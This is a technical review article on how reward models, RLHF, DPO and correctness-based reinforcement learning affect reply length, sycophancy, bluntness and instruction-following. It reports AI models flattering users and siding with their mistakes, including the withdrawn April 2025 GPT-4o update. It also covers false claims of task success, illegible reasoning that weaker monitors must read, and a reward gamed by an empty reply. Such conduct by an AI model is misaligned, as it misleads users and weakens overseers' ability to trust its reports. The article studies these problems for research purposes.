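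The length-only reward matched the learned one almost exactly in all three settings. The judges were language models simulating human raters, and they may favour long replies, so the result may partly reflect a bias in the test. That bias can't be the whole explanation, because picking the longest of eight SFT replies on WebGPT gave an average of 141 tokens and a win rate of only 48%, while the model trained for length won 56% with 118 tokens. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the policy had to reach its target length with more descriptive text. When they removed the penalty, replies grew to 167 tokens and the win rate fell to 53%.

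These were small, early RLHF models trained on small preference datasets. Developers have since built reward models specifically to avoid this bias.

### Newer reward models can penalise long answers

Some of those efforts have gone too far. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models: an older one, DeBERTa, and four recent ones at or near the top of a public leaderboard. For each school maths problem in a set, they generated a concise correct answer (171 words on average), an incorrect answer of similar length (184 words) and a verbose version of the correct answer (477 words). They then counted how often each reward model scored the correct answer above the incorrect one, where guessing would give 50%. Making the correct answer longer shouldn't change this figure.

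They also tried a correction that needs no retraining. They averaged the reward model's internal activations over verbose correct answers, subtracted the average for concise ones, and treated the difference as the direction that represents length. Removing this component from the activations gives a new score:

corrected activation = h − (p · h) p

where h is the activation for a reply and p is the length direction, scaled to length one.

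| Reward model | Concise correct answers: before / after correction | Verbose correct answers: before / after correction |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% / 45.8% | 83.7% / 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% / 78.9% | 67.5% / 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% / 84.5% | 71.0% / 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% / 81.9% | 56.2% / 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% / 75.3% | 67.7% / 69.8% |

DeBERTa couldn't distinguish correct from incorrect answers of similar length, and its 83.7% accuracy came from rewarding verbosity. The correction therefore reduced its accuracy to about chance. The four newer models penalized verbosity instead. AllenAI-Llama-8B lost 25 points of accuracy when correct answers became wordier, and the correction recovered most of them. For Skywork-Llama-8B, the improvement was too small to be statistically significant.

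The side effects on general accuracy were small. On RewardBench 2, a broad test of reward models, the average score fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. In a test on chat prompts, Fein and colleagues used each reward model to pick the best of 64 replies, before and after a length correction built from chat replies. With a statistical adjustment for length, a judge preferred the corrected model's picks for four of the five models. The correction made AllenAI-Llama-8B worse, with its corrected picks winning only 46% of the time.

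The same method also nearly eliminated a bias against hedging. Before the correction, adding "I'm not entirely sure" to a correct answer lowered accuracy by an average of 23 points.

The method failed on flattery, because agreement is often part of what makes a reply good and so is harder to subtract than length. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question that the reward model could otherwise answer correctly, the five models favoured the user's answer between 24% and 63% of the time. When Fein and colleagues removed a direction for agreement, useful agreement fell too. On one set of reasoning questions, Skywork-Qwen-8B went from siding with a wrong user 36.5% of the time to 16.0%. But on questions it had got wrong by itself, it went from accepting the user's correct answer 57.0% of the time to 16.8%.

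### Repairing the data, the reward model or the loss

Short of charging the policy for every token, a developer can intervene at several points in preference training.

Balancing the data is the most direct repair. If pairs in which the winner is 20 tokens longer outnumber pairs in which it is 20 tokens shorter, the developer drops some of the first kind until the numbers match. Singhal and colleagues did this in bands of 10 tokens, with mixed results:

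- On Stack, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.55 to −0.09. Replies shrank to 148 tokens, shorter than before RLHF, and judges preferred them to those of standard RLHF 57% of the time.
- On WebGPT, the correlation also disappeared, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing.
- On RLCD, the correlation only fell from 0.67 to 0.62, and judges preferred the new replies just 44% of the time.

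Balancing helps only if the reward model can learn something else from the remaining pairs. On WebGPT it apparently learned almost nothing else.

Another approach separates length from quality inside the reward model. ODIN, a 2024 method by Chen and colleagues, gives the reward model two outputs. It trains one to track length and the other to score quality without correlating with length, and reinforcement learning then uses only the quality score. However, ODIN uses a linear correlation, which can miss nonlinear relationships between length and the quality score.

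Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, fit a curve relating reply length to reward instead. They first train an ordinary, biased reward model, then train a small second network to predict its reward from reply length alone. In the last stage, the reward model trains on preference pairs again, with an added loss that penalizes correlation between its scores and those predictions. The two networks train alternately, eight steps each, so the curve is updated as the bias changes. The fitted curve rose almost in a straight line up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and sometimes dipped. A fixed deduction per token would therefore be too small for short replies or too large for long ones.

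Zhao and colleagues tested the result by splitting their preference pairs according to whether raters had chosen the longer or shorter reply. The table gives accuracy for reward models built on Qwen2.5-7B.

| Method | Raters chose the longer reply | Raters chose the shorter reply | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 80.7% | 56.9% | 70.1% |
| ODIN | 78.6% | 59.5% | 70.1% |
| Fitted curve | 73.6% | 65.7% | 69.8% |

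Overall accuracy hardly changed, so that figure alone would give a developer no reason to switch. But DPO on data labelled by the reward models produced replies averaging 174 tokens with the fitted curve and 254 with the ordinary model. A length-adjusted comparison also favoured the shorter replies. On IFEval, a benchmark of about 540 prompts with checkable instructions, the share of prompts with every instruction met rose from 17.4% to 19.0%. That gain is about the size of the sampling error, so it shows only that the repair did not harm instruction-following.

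DPO has no separate reward model to repair, so Park and colleagues changed its loss. For a chosen reply w and a rejected reply l, with lengths |w| and |l|, their version is:

loss = −log σ( β log[policy(w) / ref(w)] − β log[policy(l) / ref(l)] + α(|w| − |l|) )

Here σ is the logistic function, and setting α to zero gives ordinary DPO. The last term changes how much each pair influences the policy update. Suppose α is 0.01, the value used for one of the paper's dialogue models, and a rater chose the considerate pancake reply over the curt one, which is 40 tokens shorter. At the start of training, this pair has a weight of 0.40, rather than the 0.50 it would have in ordinary DPO. If the rater had chosen the curt reply, the weight would be 0.60. Raters can still teach the model to be considerate, but in this example choosing the shorter reply carries 1.5 times the weight of choosing the longer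 one.

With this term, replies stayed much closer to the length they had before preference training. The new models' win rates were almost 20% higher on dialogue and 15% higher on summaries than those of ordinary DPO models with the same average length, which had needed a strong KL penalty to stay brief. Ordinary DPO reached its best win rate within the first tenth of a pass through the data, when its replies had almost doubled in length, while the length-regularised model kept improving for two full passes. Park and colleagues tested only models with 2.8 billion parameters, and their method works only for a bias that the developer can already write down as a formula, which isn't possible for flattery.

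### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of a preference signal producing flattery is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025 and then withdrew. Besides praising users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI considered this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes reward agreement, and they judge a reply as soon as they have read it. A cook who is told that a doubtful recipe is brilliant may press thumbs-up before trying it. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, which led to replies that were "overly supportive but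 disingenuous".

OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward, which had been limiting flattery. This can happen even if the primary reward doesn't change. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the primary reward scores a flattering reply 0.3 below a frank one, while the thumbs signal scores it 0.5 above. If the primary reward has 80% of the weight and the thumbs signal has 20%, the frank reply leads by 0.14. If the weights shift to 60% and 40%, the flattering reply leads by 0.02, and training starts to favor flattery.

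The attribution is plausible but not proven. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't publish a comparison between two runs that differed only in the thumbs reward.

OpenAI's automatic evaluations missed the problem because none of those required for release measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the model in a live trial liked it, as one would expect if the reward and the trial both measured immediate approval. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the evaluation and trial results were positive.

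On Sunday 27 April the company responded by changing the system prompt, and the next day it began restoring the previous version of the model. It then added sycophancy tests to its release process and said that personality and behaviour problems could now block a launch, even if the evidence was qualitative. It also planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to let volunteers try some models before release.

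### Whether reinforcement learning causes flattery

Some researchers think preference training gets too much blame for sycophancy. Perez and colleagues at Anthropic found in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022) that models were about as sycophantic before RLHF as after it. A year later, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, by Sharma and colleagues, reported that some forms of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but that the model was already sycophantic when this training began.

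The most detailed evidence for this view comes from *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026), which tested three open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, at every stage of training. The table shows the average scores of the three models, and higher scores mean more sycophancy.

| Behaviour | Pretraining | SFT | Preference tuning | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer when the user objects | 67.8% | 54.9% | 52.3% | 52.1% |
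| Sides with the user's stated opinion | 71.7% | 85.4% | 88.5% | 92.9% |
| Flatters or avoids frankness in personal advice | 47.2% | 78.3% | 78.6% | 78.4% |

SFT accounts for most of the rise in the last two rows. Preference tuning increased sycophancy in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by an average of 4.2 points in those four. Yang and colleagues also found a direction in each model's activations that corresponds to sycophancy, and measured how strongly the training data activated it. The four datasets that activated it most strongly were all SFT datasets. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove that those datasets caused the sycophancy.

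The averages understate some changes because a score close to 100% has little room to rise. On the opinion test, preference tuning raised Tülu 3's score by only 7 points, from 84.8% to 92.0%, but its odds of agreeing with the user doubled, from 5.6 to 11.5.

Results for one of the same models, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3, also differ between tests. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the model agreed sycophantically more than twice as often after DPO, and that the increase lasted through RLVR. On the tests Yang and colleagues used, the model already scored above 60% after SFT, so none of its scores could have doubled.

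The same paper traces the increase to the models that wrote the DPO data. Often one model supplies the chosen replies and another supplies the rejected ones. The more sycophantic the first model was relative to the second, the more sycophantic the trained model became, even when the data contained no flattery. Preference training can therefore teach a model to flatter even if no rater preferred flattery.

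Attributing flattery to SFT doesn't explain how it got into the SFT data. OpenAI says its SFT examples include responses written by existing models, and recent pretraining data contains many conversations with chatbots. Some of the flattery a new model shows before reinforcement learning may therefore come from the preference training of older models.

Sycophancy isn't a single behaviour either. The base models in the table often gave way to objections, but Yang and colleagues' objections escalated to arguments and citations, which give a model more to respond to. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) cites work in which a bare objection rarely made base models abandon a correct answer. It also cites a finding that OLMo 2's internal response to a user's hints was largely in place after SFT.

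The mathematics of RLHF can accommodate both sides. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from the optimal policy that the KL penalty produces. For a behaviour that each reply either shows or doesn't, they derive:

change in share = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here p is the share of the reference policy's replies that show the behaviour. The average of exp(r/β) is m₁ over those replies, m₀ over the others and Z over all replies.

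Suppose the cook adds, "I think it's 1,200 g," and the reference policy agrees 20% of the time. If agreement receives 0.1 more reward and β is 0.05, m₁ is 7.4 times m₀. The formula gives an increase of 0.45, so the trained policy agrees 65% of the time. If the reference policy never agreed, p would be zero and the reward could not raise it. SFT can therefore introduce flattery that RLHF then increases, or reduces if the reward favours frankness. Shapira and colleagues found that rewards favoured agreement on many prompts, and that this bias predicted the direction in which the policy changed.

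They also derive the smallest deduction for agreement that stops sycophancy from increasing. For a single prompt, this is β × ln(m₁ / m₀), or 0.1 in the cook's case. The deduction leaves the original 20% in place, so flattery from SFT must be fixed in the SFT data. Applying it also requires knowing that the user is wrong, since deducting for every agreement would also discourage correct agreement.

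A developer can check whether the reward favours flattery before training begins. They can sample replies from the SFT model, separate those that accept a user's mistake from those that correct it, and compare the average reward of each group. If the accepting replies score higher, mild optimisation will increase flattery. Under strong optimisation, a few very high-scoring replies can outweigh the average, so the highest scores need checking too. The same comparison works for curt and considerate replies.

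### Which way preference rewards push

Most of the evidence suggests that preference training favours longer and more flattering replies. RLHF lengthened replies in all three of Singhal's settings, and DPO doubled their length in Park's experiments. All five of Fein's reward models sometimes favoured a user's mistake over the right answer. If a model becomes curt after training, an ordinary preference reward is therefore unlikely to be the cause.

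Newer reward models may over-correct for length, but the evidence for this comes mainly from maths. Fein and colleagues compared 64 replies to each open-ended chat prompt and found that three of the four newer reward models still gave slightly more reward to longer replies, with correlations between 0.07 and 0.13. The fourth, AllenAI-Llama-8B, slightly favoured shorter replies, with a correlation of −0.06. A reward model can therefore penalise long maths solutions while still favouring long chat replies.

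Preference rewards can also make a model sound blunter without shortening its replies. Fein and colleagues measured a penalty for hedging, which favours flat assertions over phrases like "I'm not entirely sure", and some users may find the resulting replies cold.

Refusals are an older exception to the push towards agreement. Lambert recalls that in 2023 a Llama 2 chat model refused to explain how to "kill" (stop) a running Linux process because it took the word literally. He attributes such refusals to system prompts and developers' choices about data and safety rather than to the training method, though critics called this "too much RLHF".

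When a model is curt, the first thing to measure is the correlation between reward and length among replies to the same prompt, using prompts like those its users send. A clearly negative correlation suggests that the correction for length bias went too far. If the correlation is zero or positive, length bias in the preference reward isn't the cause, and a length penalty, a reward against flattery, or a reward for correctness alone is more likely.

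## What rewards for correct maths and code do to replies

A verifier checks only the final answer, not how the model presents it. In theory, training leaves the relative odds of equally correct replies unchanged, but only with a KL penalty and at the optimum. Training runs in which developers reward little besides correctness show the effects on readability, length and instruction-following.

### Long reasoning and bare answers in R1-Zero

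R1-Zero's rewards for correct answers and for the right tags had equal weight, and neither depended on the wording. During training, the reasoning grew to thousands of tokens, and the count of words such as "wait", "however" and "mistake" rose five- to sevenfold. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the closing summary, the part meant for the user, gave only the final answer. A model like this could write a page of reasoning about flour and then tell the nervous cook only "750 g". It would seem long-winded if the app showed the reasoning and curt if the app hid it.

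The language mixing probably came from pretraining, since the text R1-Zero learned from was mostly Chinese and English. A verifier that checks for 750 accepts the answer whichever of the two languages the reply uses, so nothing discouraged switching. To discourage it in R1, DeepSeek-AI added the share of words in the target language to the reward. A correct maths answer earned 1, so with English as the target, a correct reply with reasoning half in Chinese earned 1.5, while a wrong reply entirely in English earned 1. The language reward therefore mostly affected how equally correct replies ranked against each other.

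DeepSeek-AI tested how the language reward affects a model with 7 billion parameters. Without the reward, the model's reasoning mixed languages more and more as training went on, while with it the language stayed consistent. The maths score was about the same in both runs, and the coding score was slightly lower with the reward. The run without the reward also shows that reinforcement learning on correctness can make readability worse, even in a model already trained on readable examples.

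R1 became readable mostly because of those examples. Annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same way, and people checked the results. The language model also expanded the bare answers into short solutions that showed the key steps. R1 then tended to reason as "I", where R1-Zero had used "we" or no pronoun. DeepSeek-AI chose this style mainly because users find first-person reasoning more engaging, but it warns that the style may also lead users to trust the model more than they should.

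Three checkpoints started from the same pretrained model, and their scores help separate the effects of the examples from those of reinforcement learning.

| Checkpoint | Training | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 | ArenaHard | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | RL only | 46.6 | 24.7 | 53.6 | 77.9 |
| R1, first checkpoint | SFT only | 71.7 | 50.1 | 77.0 | 59.0 |
| R1, second checkpoint | SFT, then RL | 72.0 | 55.8 | 73.2 | 74.0 |

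AIME is a mathematics competition, while ArenaHard and AlpacaEval 2 both use a language model to judge chat replies. The judge model received only the final summary, not the reasoning. Reinforcement learning after SFT raised the AIME score by 15 points and left the score on IFEval, which measures instruction-following, almost unchanged. One chat score rose and the other fell. R1-Zero's bare answers are therefore probably due more to the missing SFT stage than to the correctness reward. The comparison is close to a clean test of this, although the reward in that stage also included language consistency. R1's later stages, which used broader data and preference rewards, raised the IFEval score to 83.3.

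### Illegible reasoning behind readable answers

Language mixing is a mild form of a wider problem, illegible reasoning. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, a study of 14 models, found that some wrote reasoning a reader couldn't follow and then gave a coherent final answer. A verifier doesn't penalise this because it checks only the final answer.

How often it happens is less certain. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the study gave R1's reasoning an average illegibility score of 4.30, and 29.4% of examples scored above 7. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, a short research note, describes the same experiment with only the hosting company changed. The average fell to 2.30, and no example scored above 5. As far as the note's author could tell, both companies ran R1 at the same numerical precision. Some of the illegibility in the original study may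 therefore have come from how the company ran the model rather than from its training.

Illegible reasoning matters even when users never see it. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) points out that weaker models increasingly have to read the reasoning of stronger ones, either to monitor them for safety or to learn from them. But when users call a model curt, they are complaining about its visible reply. A designer should measure the reasoning and the reply separately, since a reward that improves one may not improve the other.

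### Dividing the loss by the length of the reply

The usual algorithm for this kind of training can also change the length of replies, whatever the verifier rewards. In the first section's example of GRPO, the considerate and the curt pancake reply had the same advantage (the reward relative to the group). But the original version in *DeepSeekMath* then averages the loss over the tokens of each reply:

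push on each token = advantage / number of tokens in the reply

For a wrong answer with an advantage of −1, training pushes each token down by 0.01 if the reply has 100 tokens, but by only 0.001 if it has 1,000, so long wrong answers are penalised less per token. For a correct answer with an advantage of +1, the sign is reversed, so training reinforces each token of a short answer more strongly than each token of a long one.

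Suppose the curt pancake reply has 5 tokens and the considerate one has 45, and the verifier scores them equally, so both have an advantage of 0.58. Dividing the advantage by reply length gives each token of the curt reply a push of 0.116 and each token of the considerate one a push of 0.013. The replies diverge at the first word, where training pushes towards "750" nine times as hard as towards "You", so the algorithm favours the curt reply.

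The effect on average length depends on how often the model is right. The division should shorten replies on easy prompts, where most are correct, and let them grow without becoming more accurate on hard prompts, where most are wrong.

Two later variants remove this bias. Dr. GRPO divides by a fixed constant instead of the reply's length, and also drops the division by the standard deviation. DAPO adds up the losses of all tokens in the group and divides by the total number of tokens. If a group has one reply of 100 tokens and one of 1,000, DAPO divides by 1,100, so every token with an advantage of 1 gets a push of about 0.0009.

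Replies can still grow after the change. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports output lengths, including reasoning, for many open models run on the same mathematics tests. Its results include one model trained with each variant.

| Model | Average maths score before → after RL | Tokens before → after RL |
|---|---|---|
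| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained with Dr. GRPO | 31.8 → 42.4 | 1,018 → 889 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, trained with DAPO | 38.1 → 57.3 | 924 → 4,601 |

The first model became more accurate with slightly shorter output, while the second wrote five times as much. Longer reasoning can earn more reward because it gets more answers right. The two runs also differed in model size and training data, and neither has an otherwise identical run trained with ordinary GRPO for comparison, so they don't show how much the division itself contributes.

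R1-Zero's growth in length may not have come from the division either, because the GRPO formula in *DeepSeek-R1* uses the probability of each whole reply and doesn't divide by length. Part of the growth came from a higher limit on reply length, which DeepSeek-AI doubled from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens after 8,200 steps. Both length and accuracy jumped after the change.

The KL penalty can also affect reply length. In PPO, developers usually subtract this penalty from the reward at every token, and the deductions add up over the reply. DeepSeek-AI notes that this may implicitly penalize longer replies. GRPO puts the KL term in the loss instead, so a team that switches from PPO to GRPO may unintentionally remove that length penalty.

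### Instruction-following after training on maths

Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, asked whether models that get better at maths get worse at following instructions. They built MathIF, a benchmark of 420 maths problems, from primary school to competition level. Each problem comes with one, two or three extra conditions that a program can check, such as a word limit, a language, a set closing sentence or a ban on commas. The considerate pancake reply would break the ban on commas because it contains "75 g a person, times 10".

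The best of the 23 reasoning models tested, Qwen3-14B, met every condition on only 50.7% of the problems. The conditions also made most models worse at the maths. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 72.6% to 70.0%, and that of R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model fine-tuned on R1's output, fell from 52.9% to 31.7%. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores don't show how well current models perform. The scores also can't show the effect of training, because they compare finished models.

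Fu and colleagues trained four pretrained models. For SFT, they used about 18,000 correct solutions with long reasoning, written by the model QwQ-32B. For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO with a reward for correct answers. The table shows constraint satisfaction, the share of conditions that the replies met.

| Starting model | Before | SFT | SFT, then RL | RL only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.3% | 22.7% | 20.4% | 24.0% |
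| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.1% | 21.0% | 21.1% | 27.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 23.3% | 21.0% | 20.6% | 21.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 23.5% | 22.1% | 21.0% | 22.6% |

Every kind of training lowered the score, but SFT lowered it more than reinforcement learning did. Qwen2.5-7B lost 12 points after SFT and 6 after reinforcement learning alone. When reinforcement learning followed SFT, it changed the score by at most 2.3 points. With 420 problems, a difference of less than about 5 points could be chance, so the clear losses are all in the two general-purpose models. The maths models followed few instructions to begin with, so their scores had little room to fall.

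Because the starting scores were low, this experiment provides only limited evidence about a finished assistant. Developers usually apply RLVR to a model that already follows instructions, as DeepSeek-AI did with R1, whose IFEval score hardly changed. The two results suggest that a correctness reward reduces instruction-following slightly or not at all, and that fine-tuning on long worked solutions is the larger risk.

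A small reward for format helped some models follow instructions. Fu and colleagues gave an extra 0.1 when a model used the special markers around its reasoning. For Qwen2.5-7B trained with reinforcement learning alone, this raised constraint satisfaction from 27.3% to 32.5%, almost its level before training, although the reward had nothing to do with word limits or commas. The model's average maths score fell from 28.4 to 24.8. The maths models didn't benefit from the format reward.

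### Why longer reasoning can lead to missed instructions

Among the models tested in MathIF, those that reasoned at greater length missed more constraints. This may be because harder problems need more reasoning and leave more room for error, so Fu and colleagues lengthened the reasoning artificially. Each time R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B was about to stop reasoning, they added the word "Wait" to make it continue. On the easiest problems in the set, the model met steadily fewer constraints as they raised the number of these extensions from two to eight.

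They also continued the same model's reinforcement learning with different limits on rollout length. Rollouts over the limit received no reward.

| Limit during training | Constraint satisfaction | Average maths score |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 36.6% | 36.1 |
| 1,000 tokens | 39.9% | 28.7 |
| 2,000 tokens | 36.8% | 36.3 |
| 4,000 tokens | 35.9% | 40.0 |
| 8,000 tokens | 34.1% | 39.8 |

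The shortest limit improved instruction-following but lowered the maths score by 7 points. With a 4,000-token limit, the model gained 4 points in maths and lost less than one in constraint satisfaction. Raising the limit to 8,000 tokens improved neither. The differences in constraint satisfaction are small but all in the same direction, and for this model a limit of about 4,000 tokens would have been the sensible choice.

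Fu and colleagues suspect that long reasoning puts too much text between the instruction and the answer. When they tested this by repeating the conditions at the end of the reasoning, Qwen3-32B met every condition on 59.3% of the problems, up from 43.8%, but its accuracy fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. The model could evidently follow many of the instructions it had missed.

Reasoning can make models worse at following instructions even without new training. In *When Thinking Fails*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested models on the same prompts with and without a request to think step by step before answering. On IFEval, 13 of 14 models met fewer conditions when they reasoned. Llama-3-8B's score fell from 75.2% to 59.0%, while that of Mixtral, the exception, rose from 53.0% to 56.4%. On ComplexBench, which has 1,150 prompts whose conditions depend on one another, every model did worse with reasoning.

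Li, Yu and colleagues read through the replies and found that reasoning helped with structure, such as valid data formats, and with unusual wording requirements, such as using the letter q six times. It hurt when the model planned the content but missed a simple limit, or added something helpful that broke a rule. One typical failure was adding an English explanation to a reply that was supposed to be entirely in another language. The models also put less attention weight on the words of the instruction while writing the answer.

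In this kind of failure, the model adds material that breaks an explicit request, which is a different problem from curtness or over-literalness. A user who asked for only the number would be annoyed by the considerate reply about pancakes.

Models that developers had trained to reason lost much less. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 90.6% on IFEval without thinking and 90.2% with it. DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary chat model built on the same pretrained model as R1, scored 85.2% against R1's 83.3%. Li, Yu and colleagues caution that such pairs may differ in several stages of training. Still, if rewards for correctness seriously damaged instruction-following, these scores should have dropped by more than two points.

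Some of the loss is also easy to recover. Qwen2.5-7B scored 63.6% when answering directly and 57.7% with reasoning, but 74.3% when it then checked its draft against the instructions and revised it. Two of the three smallest models did worse after checking themselves. Using a separate classifier to decide which prompts needed reasoning brought Llama-3-8B back up to 69.7%.

Tu and colleagues list weaker instruction-following as one of the drawbacks of RLVR, but they cite MathIF and *When Thinking Fails* and add no measurements of their own. They also say these drawbacks are neither inevitable nor unique to RLVR. They advise including instructions or format in the reward, or at least testing instruction-following separately, which seems right even if the average decline is small.

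### Fewer questions left unanswered

The available evidence suggests that models trained with a correctness reward decline fewer questions, which is the opposite of what one would expect if the reward made them uncooperative. Tu and colleagues gave models factual questions and counted those for which they could extract no answer. They also measured accuracy on the questions that all models of the same size had attempted, and calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

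| Model | Training compared | Not attempted | Accuracy on shared questions | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | Ordinary chat model | 1,136 | 12.5% | 0.598 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | SFT on reasoning | 102 | 10.5% | 0.692 |
| RL-Reasoning-14B | RL on reasoning | 103 | 10.0% | 0.684 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Ordinary chat model | 2,492 | 17.4% | 0.591 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | SFT on reasoning | 76 | 17.5% | 0.640 |
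| RL-Reasoning-32B | RL on reasoning | 63 | 17.1% | 0.600 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Ordinary chat model | 480 | 27.5% | 0.496 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | SFT and RL | 81 | 34.6% | 0.317 |

The three groups have different sets of questions, so the counts are comparable only within a group. In each group, the reasoning models left far fewer questions unanswered than the chat model. At 14 and 32 billion parameters, the reasoning models were no more accurate than the chat models on the shared questions, and their confidence matched their accuracy less well. R1 improved on V3 in both respects, but its accuracy on the additional questions it attempted was modest.

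The Qwen rows show that reinforcement learning isn't necessary for this change. At 14 billion parameters, SFT on reasoning alone cut the number of unanswered questions from 1,136 to 102, and the model trained with reinforcement learning left almost the same number. Tu and colleagues label R1 as an RL model, but R1 and V3 also differ in their SFT data, and R1's training included preference rewards, so the fall from 480 to 81 is the combined effect of a whole training programme.

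A correctness reward gives a model a reason to guess. If a right answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong answer. A guess with a 5% chance of being right scores 0.05 on average, so any guess that might be right is better than "I don't know". If wrong answers instead scored -1, a guess would score higher on average than "I don't know" only if it were more than 50% likely to be right. The same incentive to guess may have contributed to the false claims of success that OpenAI trained GPT-5 to avoid.

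"Not attempted" is a rough measure of cooperation. A garbled reply counts the same as a polite admission of ignorance, and Tu and colleagues acknowledge that different rules for extracting answers would change the totals. The questions also had short factual answers, so the results aren't direct evidence about whether a model will refuse to write a story or argue with the user. But if refusals increase after RLVR, the safety data or another reward is a more plausible cause than the correctness reward.

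### Being informative against being kind

Bluntness is harder to count than missing commas or unanswered questions. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) borrows a test from psychology in which someone who has baked a cake asks an expert how it tasted. The prompt states the expert's real opinion, from one to five stars, and the model picks what the expert would say from four descriptions and their negations. People who want to be both honest and kind about a one-star cake tend to choose an indirect phrase such as "not amazing".

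Murthy and colleagues then fitted a model of polite speech to the choices. It gives each phrase a value:

value = a × information + b × kindness + c × impression

Information is how well the phrase lets the listener work out the true rating, and kindness is how good a rating the phrase suggests. Impression is how well the phrase makes the speaker seem to have a particular balance of honesty and kindness. A phrase's probability rises exponentially with its value, as a reply's probability rises with its reward in the KL formula. The researchers could estimate the three weights from the choices, along with the balance the speaker wants to project, which runs from 0 for pure kindness to 1 for pure information.

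One study compared models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI without reasoning and with a low or medium reasoning budget. A low budget shifted the projected balance between kindness and information towards information by 0.23, and a medium budget shifted it by 0.21, with no significant difference between the two. Both shifts were larger than the 0.12 gap between people told to be informative, who scored 0.49, and people told to be kind, who scored 0.37.

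The separate weights changed less uniformly across models. With a low budget, Anthropic's model put more weight on information and less on kindness than the version without reasoning. OpenAI's also put more weight on information, but the change in its weight on kindness wasn't statistically significant. Google's showed no significant change in any of the three weights.

The study measured a preference for frank phrases in a multiple-choice test. It is reasonable to infer that the same models would sound blunter in free conversation. There is less support for inferring that rewards for correctness caused the difference, because OpenAI's and Google's reasoning versions were different models from the ones without reasoning, with other changes in training, and part of the effect may come from thinking before answering.

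Murthy and colleagues followed eight training runs from checkpoint to checkpoint, but those runs used preference data, with either DPO or PPO. The weights moved most in the first quarter of training. The choice of starting model mattered more than the preference data or the algorithm, and Qwen put more weight on information than Llama throughout. Still, training on UltraFeedback, a dataset built around instruction-following and truthfulness, led to more weight on information, while training on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues led to more weight on kindness. A team worried about bluntness should therefore test the starting model first and check early checkpoints instead of waiting for the end of the run.

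Instructions also easily overrode the models' lean towards information. When the prompt asked them to make the listener feel good, all of them shifted sharply towards kindness, further than people do, and their choices began to resemble flattery. When it asked for both honesty and kindness, they projected a more even balance than they did by default.

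## Rewarding checkable instructions without getting empty answers

Training on maths can slightly weaken a model's instruction-following, but developers can also reward that ability directly. They take a request, such as the pancake question, and append conditions that a program can check, such as "include exactly five numbers". A verifier checks each condition, and the reward is the share that the reply meets:

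reward = conditions met / conditions in the prompt

The considerate pancake reply happens to contain exactly five numbers (750, 75, 10, 2 and 5), so it gets the full reward of 1. The reply "1 2 3 4 5" also gets 1, although it contains no useful information for the cook.

### IFEval and IFBench

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, the benchmark behind many of the scores above. Each prompt has one to three conditions drawn from 25 types, including word limits, required and forbidden keywords, a set number of bullet points, all-lowercase text and a fixed closing phrase. In November 2023, GPT-4 met every condition on 76.9% of the prompts.

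IFEval has a strict and a loose version of each check. The strict check tests the reply exactly as the model wrote it. The loose check also tests the reply without its first line, without its last line, without the asterisks that mark bold text, and with every combination of these changes. A reply passes the loose check if the original or any altered version passes.

The choice between the strict and loose checks can affect how polite a model's replies are. If a prompt demands a fixed closing phrase, the strict check fails a reply that adds "Hope it helps" at the end, while the loose check ignores the extra line. A strict reward would discourage such courtesies wherever they break a condition. But the loose check can wrongly pass a reply that is over the word limit, because it drops a line before counting.

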